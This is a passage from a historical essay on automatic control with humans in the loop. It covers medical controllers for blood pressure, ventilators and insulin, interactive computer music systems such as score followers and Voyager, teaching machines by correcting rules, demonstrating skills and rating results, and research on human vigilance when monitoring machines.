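Doyle and colleagues report that other studies did find steadier pressure under automatic control. The results may differ because an anaesthetist in an operating theatre can watch one patient's pressure closely, while a nurse in intensive care has many other tasks. If so, the computer's main advantage was that it freed the nurse for other work, and studies that measure only blood pressure would miss most of that benefit.

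Prys-Roberts and Millard described their controller as an aid to the anaesthetist, who still had much to do. Nitroprusside sometimes set off reflexes that pushed the patient's blood pressure back up, and the program's simple model no longer fitted. The anaesthetist then had to help the controller by giving another drug to bring the patient back into the range where the model worked.

Forbes compared automated blood-pressure control after surgery to an autopilot that only taxis the plane to the gate, and thought it was a sensible place to start. He worried more about automation in complex operations, where a doctor shielded from the patient's reactions might have no feel for them when she had to take over.

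American regulators approved a commercial controller, the IVAC Titrator, in 1987. It had a supervisory program that limited the infusion rate and rejected false pressure readings, but the company withdrew it after a few years. Doyle and colleagues attribute the withdrawal mostly to practical problems. The Titrator cost too much, couldn't use the hospital's existing monitors, and needed its own pressure sensor, which was awkward to set up. It was also unclear whether steadier pressure helped patients, though some studies suggested that they went home a day earlier.

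### Instructions for the ventilator

LDS Hospital in Salt Lake City had one of the most advanced medical computer systems in the world, but its developers never published a working closed-loop controller. Reed Gardner, one of the developers, considered why in *Clinical Decision Support Systems* (2009), and much of his answer was about data. When his group began computerizing intensive care, they found that bedside measurements varied greatly in quality and that staff often entered them in batches, once an hour or at the end of a shift. A computer that treated patients from these records would often have been using out-of-date measurements.

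Thomas East, Alan Morris and their colleagues at LDS Hospital therefore had a clinician, rather than the computer, adjust the ventilator, the machine that breathes for a patient. Their patients had acute respiratory distress syndrome, a severe form of lung failure. After a blood test, the computer applied detailed rules and displayed a specific instruction, such as to change the oxygen supply. A clinician at the bedside then carried out the instruction or refused it.

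Doctors call this an open-loop system, a term Boutros also uses, because the computer doesn't operate the equipment, but a control engineer would call it a closed loop with a person in it.

The rules began as a research tool. Morris wanted to test a treatment that removes carbon dioxide from the blood outside the body, and needed to know that patients on ordinary ventilators were getting consistent care. In that trial, published in 1994, 42% of the 19 patients on ventilators survived, compared with 33% of the 21 who had the new treatment, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Earlier published results had suggested that only about 12% of patients on ventilators survived. Consistent care may explain part of the improvement, but comparisons with past patients are unreliable.

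East and his colleagues then tested the computerised rules in 200 patients at ten American hospitals, and reported the results in 1999. The computer issued 38,546 instructions over 32,055 hours, and clinicians followed 94% of them. Survival and length of stay in intensive care were no better than with ordinary care, but patients treated by the rules had less organ failure, and fewer and milder lung injuries from overinflation.

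A refusal rate of 6% comes to about 2,300 refusals, or one every 14 hours of use. Clinicians had one good reason to refuse when records were late or mistaken, because they could see at the bedside that the computer was working from the wrong numbers. The high rate of agreement is harder to interpret. Clinicians may have followed the instructions because the instructions were good, or because agreeing was easier than arguing.

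If nobody was attending the patient, Alabama's system would continue the infusion even when the measurements were wrong, whereas Utah's ventilator would stay at its current settings even when the patient needed a change.

Requiring a clinician's consent makes sense for slow treatments, but for fast ones it would cancel the benefit of having the machine. The ventilator rules produced about 1.2 instructions an hour, few enough for a busy clinician to consider each one. The Houston computer checked the blood pressure 30 times an hour, and a nurse who had to approve every change would have had little time for anything else. Gardner thought that hospitals had already made remarkable progress with clinicians in the loop, and that closed-loop control was "NOT the ultimate" form of decision support.

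### Insulin and the next meal

People with type 1 diabetes make almost no insulin, the hormone that lowers blood sugar. Too little insulin damages the body over years, and too much can cause unconsciousness within hours. In the 1970s hospitals began using the Biostator, a bedside machine that drew blood continuously, measured its glucose, and infused insulin into a vein. If the glucose fell too low, it infused sugar.

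The machine's rule used both the glucose level and how fast it was changing, much as a helmsman responds to both a ship's deviation and its rate of turn. When glucose rose rapidly, the machine gave extra insulin before the level was high. Rates of change are sensitive to small measurement errors, so it smoothed its readings over a window of five. Doyle and colleagues note that staff had to adjust the machine to each patient and that patients could not go home attached to it.

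Wearable systems replaced the tubes in the veins with a sensor and a pump that work through the skin. This made automatic insulin practical for daily life but delayed both the measurement and the insulin's effect. The sensor measures the fluid under the skin, which lags several minutes behind the blood, and insulin given there takes about an hour to reach its full effect. A meal raises blood sugar much faster than that. If the computer gives insulin only after blood sugar rises, the insulin acts late and may still be working after the meal's sugar has gone.

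The remedy is for the user to enter each meal into the computer before eating. Engineers call this feedforward, which means acting on a known disturbance before it causes an error. Most of the systems in trials in 2011 relied on some form of this help, as do most of those on sale in 2025 and 2026. The user typically enters an estimate of the carbohydrate in each meal. With one system, the iLet, the user enters only whether the meal is their usual size, larger or smaller. Researchers are testing systems that don't require users to announce meals.

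Users also replace the sensor and the pump's tubing or patch, and plan for exercise. If their glucose falls too low, they eat sugar, because ordinary pumps carry only insulin and can't reverse an overdose. If the sensor fails, they have to manage their own doses until it works again. Automatic control tends to do best overnight, when the user is asleep and has no meals to announce.

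## How did musicians perform with computers that responded?

An automatic insulin system can work despite long delays, but listeners can hear a musician come in a tenth of a second late. The music programs of the 1960s were far too slow to respond in that time. Music V, by Max Mathews of Bell Laboratories, calculated every detail of the sound. The composer Laurie Spiegel recalls in Unseen Worlds' *About These Recordings* that people left it running over a weekend to get 30 seconds of audio. Nobody could therefore shape a performance while hearing it. Brock (2022) describes in *Music-Film-Computers* how Mathews's colleague Richard Moore used Music V to make a version of a Beethoven piece for a 1972 film. The filmmaker, Lillian Schwartz, remembered critics rejecting it as "too pure, too perfect".

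### Conducting

Mathews and Moore's GROOVE, which they presented in 1970, responded at once because its computer calculated only control signals, such as those for pitch and loudness, and not the sound itself. The computer sent these signals along 14 lines to electronic oscillators, filters and amplifiers. It read the performer's knobs, switches, keyboard and joystick and updated the signals about 100 times a second.

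The computer also stored the signals on disk, so a performer could replay a piece and change only one part. 120 Years of Electronic Music's *groove systems max mathews usa 1970* reports that the first demonstration, in Stockholm, included music by Bach and Bartók. Mathews and Moore compared the performer to an orchestra's conductor, who influences how the players perform a score but does not play every note.

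The program a performer wrote determined what she could control. For *Patchwork*, Spiegel used a keypad to switch between four short melodies and four rhythms, and to play them backwards or upside down. Other controls set the reverberation, the filtering and how quickly each note died away. The computer calculated the resulting notes. GROOVE could therefore store a finished score, as in the Bach, or generate notes from rules while a performer operated the controls.

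Mathews's later Conductor program always worked from a stored score. In his chapter of *Current Directions in Computer Music Research* (Mathews and Pierce, 1989), he explains that in much written music, a performer who changes a pitch is making a mistake. Playing the right pitches is hard work but involves no real choice, so he had the computer do it. The performer controlled tempo, loudness and the balance between the voices.

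The performer beat time with a soft drumstick on the Daton, a plate about 14 inches square with a sensor under each corner. The computer used the four signals to work out where and how hard she had struck it. A joystick controlled qualities that vary within a note, such as vibrato.

Each stroke marked a place in the score, and the time since the previous stroke set the tempo. Suppose the strokes come half a second apart, one to a beat, and the next beat contains four equal notes. The computer plays them 0.125 seconds apart. If the next stroke comes after 0.6 seconds, the computer reaches the end of the beat and waits 0.1 seconds for the stroke. If the stroke comes after 0.35 seconds, the computer jumps to the new beat and skips the fourth note.

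Most conductors who tried the program preferred this close following, but it forced them to beat very evenly wherever they wanted a steady tempo. Mathews pointed out that a program could smooth the variations instead. Smoothing would keep the tempo steadier when the beat was uneven, but it would also delay the response when the conductor wanted to speed up.

Mathews then replaced the plate with the Radio Baton, which tracked two batons above a box of sensors. COMPUTE! (1991), a magazine for home-computer users, describes the cellist Ami Radunskaya performing with it. Her right hand controlled the tempo and her left hand the expression, while the Conductor program supplied the notes. Mathews found that singers often preferred to play their own accompaniments this way.

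### Following the soloist

A trumpeter has no hand free for a baton, so the computer has to find her place in the score from her playing. In 1984, Roger Dannenberg of Carnegie Mellon University and Barry Vercoe of MIT, working independently, each presented a system that did this, a technique called score following.

Dannenberg divided computer accompaniment into three parts. The computer first turns the sound into notes, then matches those notes to the score, and then times the accompaniment to fit. The matching has to tolerate mistakes, because players miss notes and add wrong ones, and the pitch detector also makes errors.

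The patent *Method and apparatus for providing coordinated accompaniment for a performance* (Dannenberg, 1988) explains the matching with a table that has a row for each note in the score and a column for each note played. Each cell contains the largest number of notes that can be matched in order between the score up to that row and the performance up to that column.

To fill a cell, the computer takes the larger of the numbers directly above and directly to the left. If the played note matches the score note in that row, the computer also adds one to the number diagonally above and to the left, and uses that sum if it is larger. Cells outside the table count as 0. Whenever a match produces a number higher than any before it, the computer reports that row as the player's new position.

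Suppose the score is C D E G and the player leaves out the D. The bold numbers are the reported positions:

| Score | After C | After E | After G |
|---|---|---|---|
| C | **1** | 1 | 1 |
| D | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| E | 1 | **2** | 2 |
| G | 1 | 2 | **3** |

The first note matches C, so the count goes from 0 to 1. When the player plays E, the diagonal cell (row D, first column) contains 1, so the count becomes 2 and the position moves to E. The missing D doesn't lower the count, because row D carried the 1 down from row C. The G then raises the count to 3.

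This rule lets the accompaniment jump ahead too easily. If the player hits G by mistake after the first C, the G matches the last note of the score, the count rises to 2, and the accompaniment jumps to the end. The program in Dannenberg's patent therefore subtracts the number of skipped score notes from the count. The count for the mistaken G is now 2 − 2 = 0, which is lower than the 1 already reached with the C, so the position does not change.

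The subtraction also makes the program slower to recognize when the performer really has skipped a note. In the C E G performance, the rating after the E is 2 − 1 = 1, which equals the previous best, so the program doesn't report a new position until the G brings the rating to 3 − 1 = 2. Until then, the accompaniment continues at its last known tempo, as most human accompanists would if they weren't sure what they had heard.

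To keep up with the player, the program fills in only a window of rows around the expected position. The window can advance by at most two score notes for each note played, and it never moves back. If a player repeats a short phrase, the program therefore reports nothing new until she passes the point she had reached before. By then the accompaniment is ahead of her and has to move back.

### Keeping time

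The accompaniment runs on a clock that counts time in the score, and each reported position resets it. In the patent's version, the computer also speeds the clock up slightly whenever it moves the clock forward, and slows it down slightly whenever it moves the clock back. These changes add up over successive notes, much as the error does in Minorsky's steering rule. Without them, the accompaniment would always be a little behind a soloist who settled into a faster tempo.

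Dannenberg also wrote rules for how the accompaniment could catch up with the soloist musically. If the accompaniment is moderately behind, it plays very fast instead of skipping notes. If the soloist has jumped far ahead, the accompaniment stops the notes that are sounding and starts again at the soloist's new place.

Detecting a note takes time, so a computer accompanist that waited for each of the soloist's notes would always be late. Dannenberg measured the delay and had the computer start every note that much earlier. He compared this to a tuba player, who has to allow for the time the instrument takes to sound. Later developers still complained that the system tended to lag.

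The patent gives examples of how the method handles mistakes, but they don't show how often it failed in concerts. Other work suggests that following a player remained difficult. *Matching Scores and Performance* concluded that no fully robust method had emerged. Its examples include a trill, which has no fixed number of notes, and a chord whose notes the player deliberately spreads out. COMPUTE! (1992) reported that, as of the previous year, an accompaniment program at Connecticut College could follow a player expertly, but only one note at a time. Even in the 2000s, a system that used a statistical model of the score achieved a total precision of about 61%, comparable to others tested in 2006.

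In *Investigating the Role of Score Following in Automatic Musical Accompaniment*, Jordanous and Smaill want a computer accompanist to respond to both expressive tempo changes and unintended errors. A late note could be either one. If the soloist is slowing down for effect, the computer should slow down too, but if she has stumbled, it may do better to keep going.

### Learning from rehearsal

Vercoe called his system the Synthetic Performer. According to an outline of his oral history from MIT Libraries (2013), it originated at IRCAM, a music research institute in Paris, where he worked with the flautist Larry Beauregard. Sensors on the flute's keys helped the computer identify notes sooner, because a player's fingers are in position before a pitch detector can identify the note. In the Christian Science Monitor's *Computers 'look' and 'listen' as they play*, Vercoe said he wanted to get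 away from the computer as a "dumb processor".

A system that follows only the current performance can't detect that a soloist is slowing down until she has started to do so. In 1985, Vercoe and Miller Puckette reduced this problem by adding rehearsals. After a run-through, the computer compared the soloist's timing with the score and stored the places where she had departed from it. In the next performance, it could use this record to anticipate that she would linger on a certain note. An insulin pump can similarly prepare in advance when its user announces a meal.

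Rehearsal helps most when the soloist plays consistently. If she rushes a phrase in performance that she always lingered over in rehearsal, the stored timing is wrong, and the computer has to fall back on following her.

### Improvising without a score

Improvisers choose pitches all the time, so Mathews's argument that performers have no real choice of pitch doesn't apply to them. They also have no score for a computer to follow.

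Joel Chadabe had been performing with a responsive computer since the late 1970s, and he called his method "interactive composing". In *Solo*, he moved his hands near two antennas to change the tempo and the mix of instrumental sounds, while a program composed the melody. He couldn't predict exactly what it would play, so he reacted to what he heard, and his reactions changed what came next. Chadabe shared control with the program, as an Apollo commander did in P66, but he wanted some of the results to surprise him.

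George Lewis, a trombonist and composer, wanted a computer that played without anyone conducting it. He began *Voyager* in the mid-1980s at STEIM, an electronic music studio in Amsterdam. Greenleaf Music's *Voyager* reprints his description of the program as a "virtual improvising orchestra". The program has 64 voices, and every five to seven seconds a routine regroups some of them into a new ensemble. The routine chooses the ensemble's instrumental sounds, scale, volume range, tempo, and one of 15 methods for generating melodies. Earlier groups can keep playing, so several kinds of music may overlap.

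Up to two people can play with *Voyager*, using an electronic keyboard or an acoustic instrument connected to a pitch detector. The program extracts features such as pitch, loudness, how often the musician plays and how far apart the notes are. It uses both the latest values and longer-term averages, which one odd note barely affects. A second routine determines how each new ensemble uses this information. The ensemble may imitate the musician, do the opposite or ignore her. For instance, if she plays high, fast notes, one ensemble might join her while another plays slowly in the bass.

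*Voyager* makes random choices that keep the music going when nobody else is playing. A musician can therefore join while it is already playing, or stop and let it continue. If the program played only in response to her, it would fall silent whenever she stopped, and she would have to begin every exchange.

### Lewis's case against the instrument

In his essay "Too Many Notes" (2000), Lewis described *Voyager* as a player with its own instrument. He argued that the program itself is not an instrument because a performer cannot control it. He gave the human performer no cue pedal or veto button, so she can influence the program only through the music she plays.

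Lewis objected to treating the computer as an instrument because that makes the human a leader and the machine a follower, unlike in the free improvisation he knew. He belonged to the Association for the Advancement of Creative Musicians, a Chicago collective of mostly Black experimental musicians, many of whom played several instruments. He connected *Voyager*'s many simultaneous voices to an African-American aesthetic in which several rhythms or lines can be equally prominent. His title, "Too Many Notes," recalls a complaint that an emperor supposedly made about Mozart. Listeners who expect one leading voice may have the same complaint about music that Lewis heard as a group of equals.

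One objection is that Lewis still controlled the program, since he wrote its rules. He accepted much of this, and argued that music programs express the ideas of the people who write them. Steinbeck likewise argues in *Listening to Voyager* that the system reflects its creator's values and experience. The equality Lewis wanted therefore applies only during a performance. A visiting saxophonist can't command *Voyager*, but she is still improvising with something Lewis designed to suit his idea of good improvisation.

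A stronger objection to Lewis's claim is that a program that ignored its partner altogether would also be impossible to control, yet nobody would call the result a dialogue. For the claim to hold, *Voyager* must be responsive as well as independent, and the player must be able to hear both qualities.

### Cypher

Robert Rowe's Cypher, from the late 1980s, made the connection between input and response easier to specify. It has no stored score. One part, called the listener, classifies incoming notes by features such as register, loudness and speed, and groups them into phrases. Another, called the player, produces music, for example by altering what the human has just played or by generating new material. The composer decides which features lead to which responses. For example, loud notes might set off trills.

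*Elucidating Human Expressive Elements Endowable* discusses Rowe's distinction between the instrument paradigm, in which the musician seems to be playing a solo on an extended instrument, and the player paradigm, in which she seems to be playing a duet with the system. Cypher could follow either paradigm, depending on its connections. If a loud note always produces a trill, a performer soon learns to play loudly to get one. *Voyager* makes this kind of control much harder because the rules for its ensembles change every few seconds.

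There are many positions in between. *The Computer-Extended Ensemble* first describes a keyboard that adds a chord to each note, then a version in which the choice of chord depends on what came earlier in the piece. Each note still has a definite effect, but a player who has forgotten the earlier passage may not be able to predict it.

### Judging the result

Researchers can check a score follower's matches against where the soloist was in the score at each moment. But a program can find every note and still accompany stiffly. An improvising program has no correct note to check, and agreement with the human is a poor measure because contrast may suit the music better.

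Musicians mostly judged these systems by performing with them. They asked whether the players wanted to play with the system again and whether the result held an audience's attention. But skilled musicians adapt to their partners. Just as McRuer's pilots made up for whatever their aircraft lacked, a good improviser can make up for a dull program by finding a use for whatever it plays, so a successful concert is better evidence about the pair than about the computer.

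A further problem is that audiences can't see what the computer is responding to. *Intelligent Musical Instruments* argues that people go to concerts partly for virtuosity, and that they may lose their sense of it when a computer interprets the performer's gestures in complex ways. Listeners can see a violinist's effort, but when a burst of notes follows a wave of the hand, they can't tell how much of it the performer controlled. Mathews's program took over the pitches because playing them was difficult, so it removed one of the things an audience might have admired.

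A stronger test of a program like *Voyager* would have musicians play with it under two conditions, without telling them which was which. The program would receive their notes in one and notes from a different performance in the other. If the musicians couldn't tell the difference, much of the apparent dialogue would be coming from them. This test would measure responsiveness, but not whether the music was good. GenJam dealt with the lack of a correct answer to that second question by making a listener's opinion part of the program.

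### Live systems in 2025 and 2026

Computers that accompany written music still detect the notes, match them to the score and time the accompaniment, the jobs Dannenberg identified. The methods have improved, and some systems now learn expressive timing and loudness from recordings of pianists. Practice apps such as Metronaut can make a recorded orchestra follow an amateur's tempo.

The larger change is in systems that generate new music. Magenta RealTime, which Google released in 2025, was trained on a large collection of recordings and produces finished audio in two-second blocks. Each block is based on the previous ten seconds and on a style that the user sets with words or sound samples. The user can mix styles while listening, much as Spiegel switched between melodies, but has far less control over individual notes. The user also can't give it a beat to follow the way Mathews's conductors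 did, because a change takes effect only in a later block.

ReaLJam, also from 2025, is closer to a duet. A person plays a melody on a keyboard, and a trained model adds chords. Dannenberg's accompanist could look ahead because it had the score, but ReaLJam has to predict how the music will continue. It plans its chords in advance, which hides the time it needs for computation, and displays them on a screen, so the player can choose notes that fit the coming chords.

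## How did people teach these machines?

A few early systems let non-programmers add to the designers' work by correcting rules, demonstrating skills or rating results. A doctor who corrects a rule has to be able to state it, but a pilot who demonstrates a skill only has to fly, and a listener can rate a jazz solo without being able to play.

### Correcting a rule

Specialists supplied MYCIN's rules on infections, mostly through a programmer. Randall Davis wrote a companion program, TEIRESIAS, so that the specialists could change the rules themselves. In *Interactive Transfer of Expertise*, Davis (1979) argues that experts struggle to say what a program should know about patients in general, but find it much easier to look at one case the program got wrong, see every fact and rule it used, and say what is missing.

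In Davis's example, MYCIN has attributed a patient's blood infection to two bacteria, *E. coli* and *Pseudomonas aeruginosa*. The doctor types that *Pseudomonas* is wrong and that two other bacteria are missing, then asks TEIRESIAS to guide the search for the fault. TEIRESIAS displays Rule 184, which produced the *Pseudomonas* conclusion. Under this rule, there is weak evidence (0.3) for *Pseudomonas* if the organism's category is unknown and it is a rod that does not hold the laboratory's violet dye and can grow with or without oxygen.

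The doctor accepts the rule but objects that the organism's category should have been known. The organism belongs to the Enterobacteriaceae, a family that includes many gut bacteria. TEIRESIAS displays the two rules that might have established this and marks the condition that stopped each one. One rule requires an infection caught in hospital, and the other is for meningitis in babies of about two months or younger. The doctor agrees that neither should have applied, so a rule must be missing.

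The doctor types a new rule in English: if the infection is primary bacteraemia (bacteria in the blood with no other known source) and the sample came from a normally sterile site, there is evidence of 0.8 for the gut family. TEIRESIAS translates the rule into code, then back into English for his approval. Because it works mainly from keywords, it wrongly turns the two conditions into four, including one that the patient caught the infection in hospital. He corrects the rule with a simple editor, but at one point deletes the wrong line and has to restore it.

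TEIRESIAS then compares the new rule with a statistical summary of the existing ones. Similar rules usually also include a condition for how the organism entered the body, so the program offers to add one and fills in "GI", the gut, from this patient's record. The doctor accepts and types his reason for adding the rule. The program then reruns the case, and all three errors are gone. Rule 184 no longer applies because the category is known, and another rule uses the category to identify the two missing bacteria.

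Davis staged this dialogue. He had created the fault by deleting a rule, and the doctor is called "Dr. Davis". Real faults can involve several rules at once. The condition about the gut ensures that the new rule works for this patient, but it may make the rule too narrow for others. Davis acknowledges a related problem: TEIRESIAS bases its expectations on the existing rules, so it may perpetuate any mistakes in them.

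MYCIN's specialists never used the whole of TEIRESIAS routinely, according to *Knowledge Engineering*, a chapter by the MYCIN group. They kept telling a programmer what to change, and the programmer edited the rules, reran old cases to check that nothing had broken, and went back to the specialist if something had. The group had assumed that a specialist could write a rule without looking at the others or learning how the program combined them. Both assumptions needed qualifying, partly because a rule's strength is hard to choose in isolation. A doctor deciding whether some evidence deserves a strength of 0.5 or 0.8 may need to see what similar evidence received.

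A later chapter, *Major Lessons from This Work*, says the group's attempts to depend less on programmers largely failed. Experts in harder subjects seemed to have less time. The group also had no tool for settling disagreements between experts, and its best solution was to put one person, a "czar", in charge of keeping the rules consistent.

### Demonstrating a skill

Davis thought his method suited tasks whose principles an expert could spell out, such as medical consultation, but not tasks like recognising speech. Flying involves both kinds of task. A pilot can explain a flight plan, but she may not know how far she pulls the stick back at take-off or what she looks at while doing it.

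Behavioural cloning gets round this by logging the state of the aircraft together with the pilot's actions. A learning program then looks for rules that would reproduce those actions. Brooks's undersea arm had also recorded a person's movements, but it could only replay them, shifted to a new starting place. A clone has to choose actions in situations that don't exactly match any in the recordings.

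Sammut, Hurst and colleagues (1992), in *Learning to Fly*, tried this with a flight simulator. As *Acquiring Control Knowledge from Examples* recounts, three people each flew a simulated Cessna 150 through the same flight plan thirty times. The researchers divided the plan into seven stages:

1. Take off and climb to 2,000 feet.
2. Level out and fly straight for a set distance.
3. Turn right.
4. Turn left, back towards the runway.
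5. Line up with the runway.
6. Descend.
7. Land.

A program built decision trees from the logs. A decision tree is a branching series of questions that ends in an action. Each stage had one tree for each of four controls (elevators, ailerons, throttle and flaps), so a complete autopilot had 28 trees. The researchers kept the three pilots' logs separate because people fly the same route in different styles, and a mixture might not have matched any pilot's style.

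One take-off tree for the elevators was very short. It set the stick level if the nose was more than 4° above the horizon, and pulled the stick back if the nose was lower and the aircraft was moving. Because the simulated aircraft responded late, the nose kept rising to about 11°, close to where the pilots usually held it. A pilot explaining take-off would probably have said 11°, but a program that pulled back until the nose reached 11° would have overshot.

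The decision trees flew the whole flight plan in the simulator, from take-off to landing. They could fly more smoothly than the pilots who taught them, because finding the pattern across thirty flights tends to filter out a pilot's occasional mistakes.

The trees were also brittle. They linked situations to actions without representing the pilot's goals, so what they had learned applied to only one flight plan. Competent pilots rarely stray far off course, so the logs contained few examples of how to get back. If turbulence pushed the aircraft into an unfamiliar situation, a tree still produced an action, but with little data behind it. A poor action then took the aircraft even further from the situations in the logs.

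*Goal-Directed Learning to Fly* (Isaac and Sammut, 2003) trained a clone of a pilot in two layers. One layer learned which goals the pilot set, and the other learned how the pilot used the controls to achieve them. The clone could then reuse its learned manoeuvres on a flight path that included new ones. Allowing for the pilots' reaction times also improved the results, presumably because a pilot responds to what she saw a moment earlier. Pairing her action with the present state therefore slightly misrepresents what she was responding to.

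### Rating a solo

A listener, whom Al Biles called the mentor, trained his program GenJam. The program began with random music and improvised over a rhythm section while the mentor typed "g" for good or "b" for bad, without having to play or explain anything.

GenJam stored its music in two populations. One contained 64 bars, each a list of eight numbers, one for every eighth note. A 0 meant a rest and a 15 meant holding the previous note. The numbers from 1 to 14 picked notes from a scale that suited the current chord, so even the random bars used only notes from that scale. The other contained 48 phrases, each a list of four bars, and several phrases could share a bar.

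Each "g" the mentor typed added a point to both the phrase and the bar that was playing, and each "b" took a point away. The mentor could type either letter several times or not at all. To breed new phrases, the program picked four at random, kept the two with the highest scores, and replaced the other two with their offspring. It made the offspring by cutting both parents at the same place and joining the start of one to the end of the other. The program bred new bars the same way.

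The program also altered some of the offspring. A standard genetic algorithm does this by flipping random bits, but Biles used operations that a musician would recognise, such as playing a bar backwards, transposing it or turning it upside down. To turn a bar upside down, the program subtracted each number from 15:

before: 5, 15, 7, 8, 0, 9, 15, 15

after: 10, 0, 8, 7, 15, 6, 0, 0

High notes become low ones, and rests swap places with held notes. The result may be dull, but it still sounds related to the original.

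Biles found the first generations tedious to listen to. After about ten, he judged the playing competent, with some good moments, and he went on to perform with GenJam on trumpet. Biles had written the program and trained the soloists to his own taste, so his opinion is decent evidence that a few simple marks can move random music towards what one listener likes, but it doesn't show how GenJam compared with a human student.

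### The fitness bottleneck

A genetic algorithm selects what survives using a score called fitness. A computer can often calculate thousands of fitness scores in a second, but a mentor has to hear each phrase at its proper speed, a limit Biles called the fitness bottleneck. Forty-eight four-bar phrases, with four beats to a bar, contain 768 beats. At 120 beats a minute, hearing one generation takes 6.4 minutes and hearing ten takes more than an hour, much of it spent on bad music.

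Pictures are easier to judge than sounds because people can compare many at once. SBART, a program for breeding abstract images, displays 20 on the screen, and the user picks the best as parents of the next generation. It is one of the systems covered in *Interactive Evolutionary Computation* (Takagi, 2001), a survey of about 250 papers. Takagi reports that fatigue usually limits a search to 10 or 20 generations. With sounds, each generation also has to be small, since people can remember only so many.

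Such short searches can still work because the program only has to find a result that the listener can't tell apart from the best one. People also rate results inconsistently, but simulations based on measured inconsistency suggested that this does little harm.

Rating helps some users much more than others. In one experiment in the survey, people lit a computer-generated woman's face and figure to create a particular impression, either by setting three lights themselves or by rating the program's attempts. Rating helped people with little or no experience but gave experienced designers no significant advantage, because they knew what they wanted and could set the lights to achieve it.

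Biles tried several ways around the bottleneck. Mentors gave their marks phrase by phrase during the solo, because judging whole melodies would be too slow and tiring, as Takagi (2002) points out in *Interactive Evolutionary Computation*, a Japanese version of the survey. In 1995 Biles let a concert audience vote, which spread the effort over many people, but the phrases took just as long to play. He also found that users had trouble believing they only had to type "g", "b" or nothing, and that they invented more complicated theories of how GenJam worked.

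The following year he and two colleagues trained a neural network on mentors' past ratings, hoping it could replace some of the mentors' listening. It failed, probably in part because a bar's quality depends on what comes before it, so the same notes can deserve a "g" in one phrase and a "b" in another.

GenJam could later trade phrases with Biles. It converted what he had played into its own numbers, altered them and played the result back, so it started from material that a competent musician had already chosen. By 2002, Biles had dropped explicit fitness and wrote that GenJam was arguably no longer an evolutionary system. It now started from existing jazz phrases instead of random numbers. This removed the bottleneck, but a listener could no longer train a soloist to her own taste.

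Other researchers kept trying to predict the ratings. Takagi's table has 252 entries, counting a paper once for each of its topics. Of these, 16 concern prediction, more than any other way of reducing the user's work. Kamalian, Yeh and colleagues (2006), in *Reducing Human Fatigue in Interactive Evolutionary Computation*, estimated people's scores for designs of a microscopic vibrating part, in one case with only four simple rules. A small mechanical shape is probably easier to judge from measurements than a jazz phrase. Wang and Takagi (2005), in *Improving the Performance of Predicting Users' Subjective Evaluation Characteristics*, still called fatigue the biggest technological hurdle in the field.

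### What the teaching cost

The methods compare as follows:

| | Correcting rules | Demonstrating | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert's time | A dialogue for each fault, plus learning how the rules interact | Thirty flights per pilot, and more for a different plan | 6.4 minutes per generation in the GenJam example |
| What the expert could express | Anything that fits an if-then rule | A skill that is hard to put into words | A preference, without the reason for it |
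| How errors showed | A wrong conclusion, which the expert could trace to particular rules | The aircraft strayed, often with no obvious faulty example to blame | The music sounded bad, but the mark did not identify the fault |

An hour of teaching gave the machine very different information depending on the method. A mentor who gives each phrase one mark supplies 48 marks in 6.4 minutes, and none of them shows whether the rhythm or the melody was at fault. The new rule in Davis's dialogue contained a conclusion, its strength and the conditions for reaching it, and could apply to every later patient, but the doctor had to know all of that and be right about it.

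Finding the cause of an error was hard with every method. The MYCIN group left identifying a faulty rule largely to the expert, because it took so much expertise. GenJam applied the mentor's criticism to whatever was playing when the mentor typed, even if the problem had started a bar earlier. When a clone flying an aircraft misses the runway, the error may have occurred several stages earlier, and reading the trees one by one might not reveal where.

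Another advantage of rules was that the group could rerun old cases after every change. If a correction fixed one patient's diagnosis but spoiled another's, they would see it in the results, provided somebody had saved a suitable case. GenJam had no equivalent, because earlier phrases had no correct answers to check against.

### What came of it

Much of TEIRESIAS ended up in EMYCIN, a version of MYCIN without the medical knowledge, which people used to build expert systems on other subjects. The flying experiments led directly to work with reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trial and error, guided by a numerical reward. Morales and Sammut, in *Learning to Fly by Combining Reinforcement Learning with Behavioural Cloning* (2004), used recorded flights to narrow down the actions worth trying, and added a phase of exploration. Exploring can take a program into situations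 its teachers never got into, and the first clones had lacked that experience.

The connection between GenJam and later training from human feedback is much looser. Biles's failed neural network resembles a modern reward model, a program that learns to predict people's judgements so that another program can train on the predictions, but this doesn't show that one led to the other. In 2017, Paul Christiano and his colleagues trained programs from people's choices between short video clips. They cited some work on interactive evolution as related, but based their method on research in reinforcement learning from preferences.

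## Why do people miss the failures of a machine they monitor?

Nurses in the Alabama heart unit, helmsmen beside a gyropilot and the operator of Brooks's undersea arm all spent much of their time watching a machine that was working properly. Fitts and his colleagues warned in 1951 that people do this badly. Attention fades during a long watch. People also check a reliable machine less often, which may be sensible, and they lose track of what the process is doing. Over months or years they may lose the skill to take over. These causes need different remedies, since rest can restore attention but not lost skill.

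### The clock test

During the Second World War, British airmen on long patrols over the Bay of Biscay watched radar screens for German submarines. According to *Vigilance and Target Detection*, trained and motivated observers missed more blips the longer they watched. The Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to study the observers' vigilance, the ability to stay alert for rare signals over a long period.

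Shalev's *Mackworth's clock is still ticking* describes the test that Mackworth published in 1948. A six-inch pointer moved around a blank white face in equal steps, one per second. Participants had to report when it took a double step, which happened twelve times in 20 minutes. Their accuracy fell by about 10% after the first half hour, then more slowly for the rest of the two-hour session.

A half-hour break restored performance completely. Some participants also had to listen for a telephone call, and this extra task made them perform worse overall. When the call came after an hour, with a message urging them to try harder, they improved sharply. Mackworth told others to expect more signals when an aircraft on a second display entered a danger zone, but this warning had no effect.

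A person may miss a signal because they see a doubtful movement and decide not to report it. Signal detection theory distinguishes between sensitivity (how well someone can tell a signal from a non-signal) and the criterion (how much evidence they want before reporting a signal). In Mackworth's test, the signal was a double step, which made up 12 of every 1,200 steps, or 1%. A participant who had learned how rare double steps were had good reason to want more evidence before reporting one.

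Researchers still disagree about whether people become less sensitive to signals during a watch or more cautious about reporting them. *The vigilance decrement* (2025), a historical review, describes a 1969 experiment by Baddeley and Colquhoun in which people looked for a slightly enlarged disc in a row of six. Correct reports and false alarms both tended to fall with time, while sensitivity stayed the same. But Jane Mackworth and Taylor had found in 1963 that sensitivity fell in a version of the clock test. People may also stop looking for a while, which reduces both correct reports and false alarms and so can resemble caution in the data.

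### Bainbridge's argument

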